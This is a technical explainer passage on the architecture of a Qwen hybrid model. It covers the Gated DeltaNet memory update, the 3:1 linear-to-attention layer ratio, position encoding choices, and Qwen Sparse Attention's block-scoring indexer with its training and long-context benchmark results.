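The Qwen3-Next preview was a good guide to the layout of Qwen3.5, but not to its size and abilities. Qwen3-Next handled only text, while Qwen3.5 learned from text and images together from early in training. The vocabulary grew from about 152,000 entries to 248,320, and Alibaba increased the number of supported languages from 119 to 201. The largest Qwen3.5 model was five times the size of Qwen3-Next.

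The hybrid layout also spread beyond sparse models. When only the 397B version of Qwen3.5 was available, *Qwen3.5: Nobody Agrees on Attention Anymore* raised the question of whether smaller versions would adopt it. By August 2026, the dense Qwen3.8-27B used the same 3:1 pattern, according to the teardown of the configuration files. The 2.4-trillion-parameter model that Alibaba released two weeks before Flash-Next also uses it, and Qwen describes that model as built on the foundation of Qwen3.5.

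### What Flash-Next kept and what it changed

Flash-Next has the same number of layers and experts as Qwen3-Next, but its vectors are 25% longer (2,560 numbers instead of 2,048) and its experts are 25% wider (640 instead of 512). Each expert is therefore 1.56 times as large. The larger experts add 43.5 billion parameters, nearly all of the difference between Qwen3-Next's 80 billion and Flash-Next's 125 billion.

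By a count from the two model cards, active parameters rose from about 3.2 to 6.0 billion, and the experts account for only a third of the increase. Token mixing added about 1.2 billion, because Gated DeltaNet went from 32 value heads to 48 and attention from 16 query heads to 24. The new Gated Residual added 0.6 billion. Because of these two additions, Flash-Next has the highest active share of the four models with 512 experts, even though all four have equally sparse routing.

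Some less visible parts are also inherited. In Qwen3, some of the learned scaling factors in the normalization steps had grown abnormally large. Qwen3-Next therefore used zero-centred normalization:

$$\mathrm{Norm}(x) = \frac{x}{\mathrm{rms}(x)} \odot (1 + \gamma)$$

Here rms(*x*) is the root mean square of the vector's entries and γ is learned. The optimizer applies weight decay to γ, which constantly pulls it towards zero. Because of the added 1, this pulls the scaling factor towards 1 instead of 0. The factor therefore can't grow without limit, and weight decay doesn't shrink the signal away. According to the technical report, Flash-Next uses this normalization throughout. It also keeps the output gate that Qwen3-Next added to attention, which lets each layer scale down what attention has retrieved. The larger vocabulary and the ability to process images come from Qwen3.5.

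The team first trained Flash-Next with full attention in every fourth layer, as in Qwen3-Next, and switched those layers to Qwen Sparse Attention only during continued pretraining.

The Qwen Team compared three versions of the model in the opening phase of the real training run to measure how much the new parts add to the inherited design. All three were trained with Muon on the same 276 billion tokens in the same order. Adding the Gated Residual to the Qwen3.5 structure lowered the loss by 0.026. The complete Flash-Next recipe, with a refined Gated Residual and the n-gram tables, lowered it by a further 0.032. Together, these changes raised the typical probability of the correct token by about 6%. The versions aren't equal in size, since the tables add 51 billion parameters, and 276 billion tokens is early in training.

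### Qwen3.7-Plus, the model used for comparison

The technical report's main comparison is with Qwen3.7-Plus (397B-A17B). That model's weights are not public, as Qwen's list of open releases goes from Qwen3.6 directly to Qwen3.8. It is almost certainly a later model with the Qwen3.5 architecture. Its total and active parameter counts match those of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, the hosted version of that model was called Qwen3.5-Plus, and the technical report cites the same source for the 397B predecessor as for Qwen3.5.

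The two models differ, though. Qwen3.7-Plus scores higher on the tests that appear in both model cards. It scores 75.8 against 69.3 on SWE-bench Multilingual, which tests software repairs in several programming languages, and 81.0 against 66.8 on AndroidWorld, which tests phone use. Alibaba evidently improved the model by training it more or better, without making it larger.

The Qwen Team calls Qwen3.7-Plus its previous flagship, but matching it doesn't mean matching the best model of that generation, because Alibaba also had Qwen3.7-Max. Qwen has published scores for both models on ten tests. Max leads on six, including SWE-bench Pro (60.6 against 55.8) and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions (41.4 against 34.7). Plus is slightly ahead on three, and they tie on one.

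If Qwen3.7-Plus has the Qwen3.5 architecture, it has the same number of experts, routing and 3:1 pattern as Flash-Next, so those features can't explain why Flash-Next needs so much less computation to reach similar scores. The difference must come from the new components, the optimizer and its settings, or the training data, and Qwen has published no comparison of the data.

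## Why do three layers in four use Gated DeltaNet?

A Gated DeltaNet (GDN) layer compresses the preceding text into a fixed-size memory, so the computation per token doesn't grow with the length of the text. That is the main reason Qwen uses GDN in 36 of the model's 48 layers. The other 12 use attention because a fixed-size memory can't hold every detail of a long text. In Qwen's tests, this mixture also scored higher than using attention in every layer, though the reason for that is less clear.

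### A matrix that stores pairs

GDN is a form of linear attention, which drops the softmax and weights each earlier value by the match between query and key itself. That allows us to rearrange the sum:

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} v_j\,(k_j \cdot q_i) = \Big(\sum_{j \le i} k_j v_j^{\top}\Big)^{\!\top} q_i = S_i^{\top} q_i$$

Each term *k v*ᵀ is a matrix that contains the product of each number in the key with each number in the value. *S* is the sum of these matrices over all tokens so far. The layer needs only *S* to compute its output, so it can discard each key and value after adding their matrix to *S*.

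*S* stores key-value pairs. If all keys have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, reading with a query equal to one key returns exactly the value stored under it, because the query's dot products with all other keys are zero. But keys in Flash-Next have 128 dimensions, so at most 128 of them can be mutually perpendicular. With more pairs than that, the stored values start to mix. *Gated Delta Networks* (Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh, 2024), the paper that introduced GDN, attributes linear attention's poor exact retrieval to these collisions.

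Plain linear attention also has a problem with repeated keys. If a text gives a new value for something it mentioned before, plain linear attention adds the new value to the old one instead of replacing it.

### Writing only the error

GDN therefore checks what the memory already contains before it writes. For each token, a head does four things:

$$\tilde S = \alpha_t\, S_{t-1} \qquad \text{(let the old memory fade)}$$

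$$e_t = v_t - \tilde S^{\top} k_t \qquad \text{(compare the new value with the stored one)}$$

$$S_t = \tilde S + \beta_t\, k_t e_t^{\top} \qquad \text{(write the difference)}$$

$$y_t = S_t^{\top} q_t \qquad \text{(read)}$$

Both α and β are between 0 and 1. Suppose the model is reading a program that sets x = 3 and y = 10, and later x = 5. To keep the matrix small, let the key for x be (1, 0), the key for y be (0, 1), and each value be a single number. After the first two assignments, the memory is (3, 10). The third assignment has the key for x again, with α = 0.9 and β = 1. The memory first fades to (2.7, 9). The stored value for x is now 2.7 and the new value is 5, so the error is 2.3, and adding it to the stored value gives 5.

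Other rules give different results for the same assignment:

| Update rule | Stored for x | Stored for y |
|---|---|---|
| Plain linear attention | 8 | 10 |
| Decay only, α = 0.9 | 7.7 | 9 |
| Error correction only, β = 1 | 5 | 10 |
| GDN, α = 0.9, β = 1 | 5 | 9 |
| GDN, α = 0.9, β = 0.5 | 3.85 | 9 |

Writing only the error to the memory follows the "delta rule", a learning rule from 1960. Each write is one step of gradient descent, the basic method for training neural networks. The memory is a tiny linear model that learns to predict values from keys as the layer processes the text, with β as its learning rate and α as its weight decay.

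Yang and colleagues tested what each half of the rule contributes. They trained models with 1.3 billion parameters and had them find one item in a long text. DeltaNet has only the error correction and Mamba2 only the decay. The scores are percentages:

| Task | DeltaNet | Mamba2 | GDN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passkey in repetitive filler, 8K tokens | 98.8 | 30.4 | 91.8 |
| Number in real essays, 4K tokens | 18.6 | 56.2 | 92.2 |
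| Long random ID in real essays, 4K tokens | 22.4 | 4.6 | 27.6 |

Repetitive filler contains little to store, so a model does best without decay. Real essays fill the memory with irrelevant material, which makes the number hard to retrieve unless old content decays. GDN handles both kinds of text, but it still failed to retrieve most of the random IDs, and it found the number only 29.6% of the time when the essays were 8K tokens long.

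### The gates and the short convolution

The layer computes both gates from the current token's vector *x*:

$$\beta_t = \sigma(W_\beta x_t), \qquad \alpha_t = \exp\!\big[-e^{A}\,\mathrm{softplus}(W_\alpha x_t + b_\alpha)\big]$$

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Softplus turns any number into a positive one, so α is always between 0 and 1. *A* and *b* are learned constants that set how fast a head forgets by default. A head can keep its memory by setting α near 1 or clear it by setting α near 0, for example when a new document begins. A stored value halves in 69 tokens at α = 0.99 but takes 693 tokens at α = 0.999.

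Before the layer writes to its memory, the queries, keys and values pass through a short convolution, which replaces each number with a weighted sum of that number at the current token and the few before it. This helps because a value and its label are usually at different positions. In "capital: Lima", the convolution lets the layer store "Lima" under a key that includes "capital". The layer then rescales queries and keys to length 1. With longer keys, a write could overshoot the correct value, and repeated writes could make the memory grow without limit.

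After reading, the layer normalizes the result and multiplies each number in it by an output gate:

$$o_t = W_o\big[\sigma(W_z x_t) \odot \mathrm{Norm}(y_t)\big]$$

A memory read returns something even when nothing relevant is stored, and the gate can suppress that result. The original GDN used SiLU, which has no upper limit, for this gate. Qwen switched to a sigmoid, which can only scale the result down. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* reports consistent improvements from this change but gives no figures.

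Yang and colleagues removed parts of a GDN model with 400 million parameters and measured perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better. The full model scored 27.35. Perplexity rose to 28.95 without the short convolution and to 29.12 without the output gate, so both parts help, even though they look minor next to the memory matrix.

### What a fixed-size memory saves

Each GDN layer in Flash-Next has 48 value heads and 16 query-key heads, so three value heads share each query and key. Every value head has its own gates and its own 128 × 128 matrix. At 16 bits per number, all the matrices together take up

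$$36 \times 48 \times 128 \times 128 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 57 \text{ MB}$$

for a conversation of any length. The model card, as Unsloth reproduces it, gives these dimensions but not the precision of the matrices. Software that keeps them at 32 bits needs 113 MB.

Each of the 12 attention layers adds 2 kilobytes per token to the KV cache, or 24,576 bytes for all of them together. The totals compare as follows:

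| | Per token | 1,000 tokens | 262,144 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| KV cache with attention in all 48 layers | 98.3 kB | 98 MB | 25.8 GB |
| KV cache with attention in 12 layers | 24.6 kB | 25 MB | 6.4 GB |
| GDN matrices in 36 layers | – | 57 MB | 57 MB |

A GDN layer's matrices take up as much memory as the keys and values of 768 tokens in an attention layer, so the GDN layer saves memory only on texts longer than that. At 262,144 tokens, the attention layer needs 341 times as much memory as the GDN layer.

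The teardown of the configuration files gives 24.75 KiB per token, or 25,344 bytes. The extra 768 bytes hold the index that Qwen Sparse Attention uses to select which tokens to read, which adds about 0.2 GB at full length. Sparse attention doesn't shrink the cache because, as LMSYS points out, it keeps all the original keys and values and just reads fewer of them. The whole saving in cache size therefore comes from having fewer attention layers.

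GDN also saves arithmetic on long contexts. Fading, comparing, writing and reading each multiply every number in the matrices once, for a total of about 3 million multiplications per token in each layer. An ordinary attention layer with Flash-Next's 24 query heads of 256 numbers needs that many at 256 tokens of context. At 262,144 tokens, it needs about a thousand times as many as a GDN layer.

### Making it fast on real hardware

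Each step of the recurrence needs the result of the previous one. This is fine in decode, when tokens arrive one by one anyway. But in training and prefill, thousands of tokens are available at once, and processing them in order would leave most of the accelerator idle.

Yang and colleagues solved this by cutting the text into chunks. Within a chunk, each token's error depends on what the earlier tokens wrote. These dependencies form a system of linear equations that the software can solve for the whole chunk with matrix multiplications, which accelerators do very quickly. Only the memory matrix has to pass from one chunk to the next.

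Even so, the standard implementation was slow enough that Qwen wrote its own, called FlashQLA. Alibaba Cloud's *FlashQLA* describes two problems with the older code. It split the work into many small programs (kernels) that repeatedly wrote intermediate results to the GPU's main memory and read them back. It also processed the chunks of each sequence strictly in order, so that step could run in parallel only across sequences and heads. A single prompt with 48 heads gives 48 pieces of work for an H200 GPU's 132 processors.

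One large kernel would avoid the trips to GPU memory, but it would make it hard to split a sequence and work on its parts simultaneously. Qwen instead uses two kernels, with a step in between that calculates the layer's memory at the start of each part. This step is worth its overhead only when there is little other work, so FlashQLA uses it when the number of sequences times the number of heads is at most 40, or at most 56 for texts of at least 8,192 tokens. A single Flash-Next prompt on one GPU therefore uses the step only if it has at least 8,192 tokens.

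In many heads, old content fades quickly, so the software can start with an empty memory a little before the part it needs and soon reach practically the same matrix. According to Alibaba Cloud, content fades this way in 60–80% of heads, and six to eight chunks are enough for the error to disappear in numerical noise. At 64 tokens per chunk, a common setting, that is about 400 to 500 tokens. The measurement predates Flash-Next, but if its heads behave similarly, most of GDN's memory covers roughly the last page of text, and a minority of heads carry information over longer distances.

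FlashQLA runs 2 to 3 times as fast as the older code in the forward pass and about twice as fast in the backward pass, which calculates the adjustments made in training. These figures cover only the GDN calculation, so the whole model speeds up by less. The library that supplied Qwen's baseline code added FlashQLA as an option in July 2026, according to Flash Linear Attention's *fla core*.

### Why every fourth layer still uses attention

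A model made only of GDN layers would be even more efficient, but it would be worse at retrieving information from its input. On six retrieval tasks with real documents of up to 2K tokens, Yang and colleagues measured an average score of 30.6 for pure GDN and 37.0 for an ordinary transformer. Two hybrids with some attention layers scored 39.0 and 40.1.

*A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) varied the ratio of linear to full attention layers for several kinds of linear attention. General language scores hardly changed. Retrieval scores were between 0.1 and 0.35 with no full attention layers and about 0.42 with only full attention layers. Most designs reached or passed that level with three linear layers per full attention layer, and Gated DeltaNet did best at this ratio.

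The Chinese developer Moonshot AI found much the same with Kimi Linear, a model that uses a close relative of GDN. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives its perplexities:

| Linear layers per attention layer | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.77 |
| 1 | 5.66 |
| 3 | 5.65 |
| 7 | 5.70 |

The difference between using one and three Gated DeltaNet layers per attention layer is negligible, so the case for three is mainly that it halves the number of attention layers and therefore the size of the cache. The Olmo Hybrid team cites both Moonshot's and Qwen's models, and its 3:1 ratio follows from an earlier Olmo model in which three quarters of the layers already used a form of attention that needs less compute. *What Broke & Why* therefore overstates the agreement by treating the ratio as something the three groups found independently.

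Qwen's technical report does not compare ratios for Flash-Next. It says only that 3:1 is a good balance between efficiency and quality, and that the attention layers are especially important for long contexts.

### Qwen's comparison with full attention

The Qwen Team did compare three types of token mixing at the 3:1 ratio or with attention throughout. It trained three 25B-A3B models with 28 layers, first on 400 billion tokens with a context of 4K and then on 80 billion with a context of 32K. One used full attention in every layer. In the other two, three out of four layers used either GDN or sliding-window attention, in which each token can read only the most recent tokens, here 128. The technical report gives these scores:

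| Benchmark | Full attention | Sliding-window hybrid | GDN hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 62.65 | 66.30 | 66.26 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder knowledge) | 37.59 | 40.67 | 42.82 |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level knowledge) | 21.76 | 22.45 | 23.45 |
| MATH | 49.40 | 45.48 | 53.98 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 75.13 | 74.22 | 77.07 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 63.78 | 65.88 | 68.72 |
| MMMLU (knowledge in many languages) | 47.74 | 51.33 | 54.83 |
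| EvalPlus (Python code) | 51.01 | 52.12 | 49.71 |
| MultiPL-E (code in many languages) | 39.73 | 41.93 | 47.48 |
| **Average** | **49.87** | **51.15** | **53.81** |

The GDN hybrid beat full attention on every test except EvalPlus. It probably has no general weakness in code, since it scored nearly 8 points higher than full attention on the other coding test. Surprisingly, the sliding-window hybrid also beat full attention on seven of the nine tests, although most of its layers attend to only 128 tokens. This much simpler replacement for full attention achieved about a third of GDN's 3.9-point advantage.

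A GDN layer differs from an attention layer in its memory, its gates and its convolution, and the Qwen Team notes that the comparison doesn't show which component causes which improvement. The team also doesn't say whether the three models had equal numbers of parameters. In Flash-Next, a GDN layer has about 13% more parameters than an attention layer. There are no repeated runs, so it's hard to tell how much of a one-point difference is chance. None of the nine tests needs a long context, where GDN saves the most and a fixed-size memory is most likely to fail.

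Independent evidence comes from *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Allen Institute for AI. It compares a dense 7B model that has three GDN layers per attention layer with Olmo 3 7B, which has sliding-window attention where the hybrid has GDN. The two models are close in size and training method. The hybrid needed 49% fewer tokens to reach the same score on MMLU. On the long-context benchmark RULER, it scored 76.9 at 64K tokens, against 70.9 for Olmo 3 with the same method of extending the context. It scored lower on code after pretraining (17.1 against 19.6) but slightly higher after further training on selected data (32.9 against 32.1). These results support Qwen's finding that GDN beats sliding-window attention, at a different model size and without experts, but they don't show how GDN compares with full attention in every layer.

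Merrill and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why hybrids might learn better. Some tasks require a model to track a long series of changes, such as a program's repeated swaps of its variables' contents. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't do this for arbitrarily long texts. Their version of GDN can, because it doubles β in the erasing part of the update. For the key (1, −1)/√2, full erasure at normal strength replaces each of two stored values with their average, while double strength swaps them. Qwen's GDN doesn't double β, so the proof doesn't apply to Flash-Next, and the reason for its better benchmark scores remains unclear.

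### Why the attention layers kept their position signal

Attention by itself ignores word order: shuffling the earlier tokens along with their keys and values leaves the result unchanged. Most models fix this with rotary position encoding (RoPE). It treats the numbers in each query and key as pairs, and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. If *R* with subscript *i* is the rotation for position *i*, then

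$$(R_i\, q) \cdot (R_j\, k) = q \cdot (R_{j-i}\, k)$$

so the match depends on how far apart the tokens are. Flash-Next rotates only 64 of the 256 numbers in each attention head.

Even this much position encoding looks unnecessary in a hybrid. GDN processes tokens in order, and recent tokens affect its memory more, so the vectors that reach an attention layer contain information about order. *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (2026) found that attention layers without any position encoding (NoPE) pick up this recency signal and strengthen it from layer to layer. Kimi K3, a large model from Moonshot AI, uses NoPE layers.

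Several hybrid models even did better on long contexts without RoPE. In small sliding-window hybrids of 0.22B and 0.66B parameters, *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) found that NoPE improved long-context scores and left short-context scores about the same. Merrill and colleagues removed RoPE from Olmo Hybrid late in training, and its RULER score at 64K tokens rose from 76.9 to 85.0. *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1* (2026) gives a possible reason. In models with both kinds of attention, NoPE attention spreads more widely over the text and is better at roughly locating the relevant part.

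Qwen kept RoPE because its NoPE version, which had looked fine in pretraining, was prone to endless generation after post-training. The technical report doesn't give the rates or explain the cause. One guess is that a model without exact distances is worse at detecting that it is repeating something it has just written. Moonshot released Kimi K3 with NoPE, so the problem is probably not inevitable in hybrids and may depend on the post-training. Qwen expects its models to reason and use tools at great length, so endless generation is a serious failure, and keeping RoPE avoided it.

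RoPE makes the context harder to extend. The model has learned only the rotations that occur within 262,144 tokens, so a longer context requires rescaling the angles. The model card recommends doing so only when necessary, because common serving software applies the same rescaling to every text, which can worsen results on short ones.

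## How does Qwen Sparse Attention choose what to read?

Qwen Sparse Attention (QSA) divides the earlier text into blocks of four tokens and scores every block with a small component called the indexer. Each attention layer then reads only the 512 highest-scoring blocks, or about 2,048 tokens, however long the text is. All 12 attention layers in Flash-Next use QSA, as does the multi-token prediction module. QSA makes long contexts require much less computation, but the amount still grows with length because the indexer scans the whole text for every new token.

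### The method it builds on

QSA is a modified version of DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA), which the Chinese developer DeepSeek described in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). Attention often puts most of its weight on a small share of the tokens, so a layer that could tell in advance which ones matter could skip the rest. DSA makes a cheap guess. Its indexer computes a few short query vectors for the current token *t* and one short key vector for each earlier token *s*, and combines them into a score:

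$$I_{t,s} = \sum_{j} w_{t,j}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(q_{t,j} \cdot k_s)$$

Here *j* runs over the indexer's heads, *w* is a weight that depends on the current token, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The layer then runs its main attention on the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores.

The main attention's computation now grows only in proportion to the length of the text, but the indexer still compares every token with every earlier one, so its computation grows with the square of the length. Each comparison is a small calculation because the indexer has few heads and can use 8-bit numbers, but the total is still large for long texts. To address this problem, the later paper *ADIndex* (2026) proposes an indexer that needs less computation.

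*IndexCache* (Bai, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports timings that show how much time the indexers add in a 30B model that uses DSA. A prompt of 200,000 tokens took 19.5 seconds with all the indexers, 13.7 with half of them and 10.7 with a quarter. Removing half saved 5.8 seconds and removing three quarters saved 8.8, so the full set must take about 11.7 seconds, or 60% of the total. At 10,000 tokens, the same calculation gives roughly a third.

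### From four tokens to one score

QSA shortens the indexer's scan by scoring blocks instead of single tokens. The indexer first computes a key of 128 numbers for each token. It then averages the keys of four consecutive tokens and rescales the result to a standard size:

$$\bar k_b = \mathrm{Norm}\!\left(\frac{k_{4b} + k_{4b+1} + k_{4b+2} + k_{4b+3}}{4}\right)$$

After averaging the keys in a block, the indexer applies RoPE to 64 of the 128 numbers, using the position of the block's first token. If it applied RoPE before averaging, keys that had pointed the same way would point in different directions and partly cancel in the average. In standard RoPE, the fastest pair of numbers rotates by one radian per token, so averaging four identical keys after rotation would shrink that pair to 47% of its original length.

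For the current token *i*, the indexer computes four queries of 128 numbers each, normalizes and rotates them, and compares all four with each block's key:

$$I_{i,b} = \sum_{h=1}^{4} \mathrm{ReLU}(q_i^h \cdot \bar k_b)$$

LMSYS's version of the formula also divides by √128, which doesn't affect the ranking. Because of ReLU, a bad match in one head can't cancel a good match in another. With two heads, a block whose matches are 3 and −2 scores 3 and beats a block with 1 and 1, which scores 2. Without ReLU, the first block would score 1 and lose. DeepSeek says it chose ReLU for speed. Unlike DSA's formula, QSA's doesn't weight the heads.

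The layer ranks only complete blocks. It keeps the best 512, expands them to their 2,048 tokens, and adds the tokens after the last complete block, of which there are at most three. With positions numbered from 0, token 10 has two complete blocks behind it (0–3 and 4–7), so the layer automatically adds tokens 8, 9 and 10. Token 11 completes the third block, so there are no tokens to add. Once a text has more than 512 complete blocks, a token that completes a block attends to itself only if that block ranks among the best 512, though a trained indexer presumably gives nearby blocks high scores.

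Finally, the layer runs ordinary attention over the selected tokens, using their original keys and values. It uses the averaged keys only to select tokens, and all 24 attention heads share the same selection.

A context of up to 2,051 tokens has at most 512 complete blocks and three left-over tokens, so the layer reads everything and QSA gives the same result as full attention. Several of Qwen's tests probably stay mostly within that limit, so they provide little evidence of how well the selection works.

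### A million tokens, on paper

With a million tokens of context, the indexer scores 250,000 blocks and the layer reads 2,048 tokens, or 0.2% of the text. The published dimensions give the following cost for processing one more token in one layer, with 16 bits per stored number:

| | Full attention | QSA |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks scored | – | 250,000 |
| Tokens read | 1,000,000 | 2,048 |
| Multiplications in the indexer | – | 128 million |
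| Multiplications in attention | 12.3 billion | 25 million |
| Data read from memory | 2.05 GB | 68 MB |

QSA needs about 80 times fewer multiplications and reads 30 times less data. The indexer accounts for most of what remains. The indexer alone would need 512 million multiplications if it kept the same four heads but used one key per token, as in DSA.

Even divided by four, that work still grows linearly with context length. For each additional token of context, the 12 indexers read 768 more bytes per generated token, according to the teardown of the configuration files. Full attention would read 24,576 more.

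QSA doesn't shrink the KV cache, because a later token may select any block. It also adds averaged indexer keys, but the serving software can discard the four separate keys used to compute each average. LMSYS reports that this makes the index 80% smaller than it would be if it stored both.

### Kernel speed and model speed

The measured speedups are far below these ratios. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* reports that QSA at a million tokens is 7.6 times as fast as full attention in prefill and 4.9 times as fast in decode. Both figures include the indexer's running time. The Qwen Team timed prefill on a single prompt in chunks of 16,000 tokens, and decode on four conversations at once with three draft tokens each. QSA was faster from 64,000 tokens upward, and the speedup grew with context length.

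Full attention is easier to run efficiently because it consists of large, regular matrix multiplications. For every token, QSA has to find the top 512 of 250,000 scores and then collect small pieces of data from all over the cache. In the decode test, full attention could also read the cache once for a conversation's next token and its three draft tokens, but under QSA each of those tokens may select different blocks. SemiAnalysis, which benchmarks whole serving systems, warns that theoretical sparsity is a poor predictor of the speed users get, and lists irregular memory access and building the index among the reasons.

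The figures of 7.6 and 4.9 also cover only the attention kernel, the program that does this one calculation. The model still has to run its experts, its GDN layers and everything else. If attention took up a share *f* of the original time and becomes *s* times as fast, the whole model speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{(1 - f) + f/s}$$

We can roughly estimate the decode speedup by assuming that time depends only on the amount of data read. For a single conversation with a million tokens of context, the accelerator reads about 12 GB of parameters per generated token and, with full attention, 24.6 GB of keys and values. Attention then takes 67% of the time, so making it 4.9 times as fast would make decode about 2.1 times as fast. At 262,144 tokens, attention takes only 35% of the time, so even infinitely fast attention would make decode at most about 1.5 times as fast.

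Measurements on a similar hybrid model are consistent with this. *Self-Indexing Attention for Compression-Compatible Sparse Long-Context LLM Inference* (2026) applied a different sparse method to Qwen3.5-9B, which uses full attention in 8 of its 32 layers. With 64,000 tokens of context and four conversations at once, the first token arrived 1.35 times as fast and decoding ran 1.23 times as fast. The paper says the gains are modest partly because the method doesn't change the other 24 layers.

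Alibaba reports that Flash-Next has 8.6 times the prefill throughput of Qwen3.7-Plus at a million tokens, a widely quoted figure that NVIDIA repeats. The test doesn't isolate the effect of QSA, because the models differ greatly in size and 90% of each prompt was already in the cache.

### Reusing a selection for draft tokens

The indexer would be a particular burden for multi-token prediction, in which a prediction module drafts tokens and the main model checks them all in one pass, keeping those that match its own predictions. Drafting is worthwhile only if it takes very little compute, but the prediction module is itself a QSA layer, so each draft token would need a new scan of the whole context.

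The Qwen Team therefore runs the indexer once and reuses the selection for the following drafts, an idea it took from the GLM models of the Chinese developer Z.ai. In LMSYS's implementation, the module first processes the tokens that the main model has just accepted, which requires a scan anyway. The software saves the selection for the last of these tokens and adds each new draft token to it. The best blocks are unlikely to change much over three or four tokens. A slightly outdated selection may make the drafts worse, but the main model checks them with its own fresh selection, so a bad draft wastes time without affecting the answer.

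Each round can produce up to five tokens: four drafts and one token from the main model. The Qwen Team measured an average of 4.06 tokens per round with full attention and 4.07 with QSA and reuse, and the two differed by no more than 0.03 on any of the five test sets. SemiAnalysis used three drafts per round, with extended reasoning turned off, and measured 3.24 tokens out of a possible four.

However, Qwen's five test sets contain short chat questions, school mathematics, competition mathematics and small programming tasks. Most of these probably fit within 2,051 tokens, where QSA reads everything, so a reused selection can't leave anything out. LMSYS reports that reuse left the accepted length unchanged, but gives no figures by context length. The method is likely to work on long texts too, but the published results don't establish this.

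### Training the indexer

A new indexer has random parameters, so it would select random blocks. Ordinary training can't easily fix this, because each block is either selected or not. A slightly different score usually leaves the selection the same, so the prediction loss doesn't indicate which way to adjust the score. The Qwen Team instead trained the indexer to imitate full attention, a technique called distillation.

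To create the target, the team added up the attention weights of all heads for each earlier token and rescaled the totals to sum to one. The indexer scores blocks of four tokens, so the team gave each block the largest of its four weights and rescaled again. Averaging the weights would hide single important tokens. For example, a block with weights of 0.40, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.02 has the same average as a block with four weights of 0.11. Using the largest weight ranks the first block higher, as it should, because that block contains a heavily attended token.

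If *a* is the target for a block and *s* is the softmax of the indexer's scores, the training loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, averaged over all *N* query tokens:

$$L_{\text{index}} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_i \sum_b a_{ib} \ln \frac{a_{ib}}{s_{ib}}$$

It is zero when the indexer matches the target exactly, and it grows fastest when the indexer gives a low score to a block that attention weights heavily.

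Training had two stages, both with sequences of 256K tokens. In the first, the model kept using full attention and the team trained only the indexer, for 1,000 steps on about 2 billion tokens. In the second, the team switched on sparse selection and trained the whole model together with the indexer, for 8,000 steps on about 200 billion tokens. DeepSeek's first stage was about the same size, but its second used 944 billion tokens, nearly five times as many as Qwen's.

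The second stage compares the indexer with attention on the selected blocks only. The layer computes attention for these blocks anyway, so the comparison adds little work. However, the indexer gets no direct correction when it misses an important block, so it has to learn to find such blocks mainly in the first stage.

The second stage is still necessary. In the team's test models, switching on the sparse selection right after the first stage clearly lowered long-context scores, and a short period of joint training brought them back to the level of full attention. The rest of the model apparently has to adapt to attending to only part of the text. In the full model, the difference in loss between QSA and full attention then stayed on the order of 0.0001.

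### Why four tokens and four heads

The team chose the block size and the number of indexer heads by testing 35B-A3B models on RULER at lengths of up to a million tokens. Larger blocks shorten the scan but make more unrelated tokens share one key. With four tokens per block, the indexer took a quarter of the time and the model still matched full attention.

The number of indexer heads matters most in prefill, when the indexer processes thousands of queries at once. The indexer needed far fewer heads than the 24 in the main attention, and the team chose four as a compromise between speed and accuracy.

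The main alternative, which the technical report calls IndexShare, was to share selections between layers. Bai and colleagues were testing this method when they removed indexers. They had found that neighbouring layers in their DSA model selected 70–100% of the same tokens, so most layers could copy an earlier layer's selection. Without further training, the score depended heavily on which indexers they kept. Keeping every fourth indexer lowered the average long-context score from 50.2 to 43.0, but it fell only to 49.9 when a search picked which quarter to keep. When they trained each remaining indexer to serve four layers, even the evenly spaced version nearly matched its baseline (50.6 against 51.0).

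In Qwen's test, the trained version of this method fell short of full attention on RULER even when it kept half of the indexers. The Qwen Team attributes this to attention layers being less similar to each other in a hybrid. Every layer has attention in the model that Bai and colleagues used, so a selection passes directly to the next layer, whereas Qwen's hybrid has three GDN layers between one attention layer and the next, which change the token's vector more. This is plausible, but the team doesn't report how much the selections in its model overlap. Block averaging is the better choice for this architecture, since it saved more of the indexer's time and lost less accuracy.

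### How it compares with full attention

On short tasks, the model with QSA did slightly better than the version with full attention. It averaged 76.8 across eight benchmarks, compared with 75.9 for full attention, and was ahead on all of them except the multilingual MMMLU, where it scored 0.7 points lower.

The comparison shows that training with sparse attention didn't damage the model's general abilities. It doesn't show that selective reading improves answers, because most of these prompts probably fit within 2,051 tokens, where both versions read the same text. The gain is more likely to come from small differences in training or from chance.

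The long-context tests are more informative. Besides RULER, the Qwen Team used MRCR, which is harder. It contains a long conversation in which the user makes nearly the same request several times, such as for a poem on a certain topic, and the model has to reproduce one particular answer, for example the third. Qwen used the version with eight such requests:

| Test and length | Full attention | QSA |
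|---|---|---|
| RULER, up to 128K | 99.84 | 99.89 |
| RULER, 128K–256K | 99.81 | 99.62 |
| RULER, 256K–512K | 97.65 | 98.95 |
| RULER, 512K–1M | 90.08 | 93.00 |
| MRCR, 128K | 97.14 | 95.98 |
| MRCR, 256K | 94.20 | 93.00 |
| MRCR, 512K | 30.66 | 40.53 |
| MRCR, 1M | 20.71 | 26.44 |

Up to 256K, QSA loses about 1.2 points on MRCR and almost nothing on RULER. The small MRCR loss is consistent with the indexer occasionally missing a relevant block, though without repeated runs it could also be chance. The losses are small given that the layer reads less than 1% of the text at 256K.

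Beyond 256K tokens, QSA is consistently better than full attention. The technical report doesn't explain why, but one possible reason is that softmax gives every token some weight, and in a very long text these small weights add up. If the right token scores 10 higher than every other token, it gets only 2% of the total weight among a million tokens, but 91% among 2,048. QSA removes most of the weight on irrelevant tokens if the indexer finds the right block.

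### Can the model use a million tokens?

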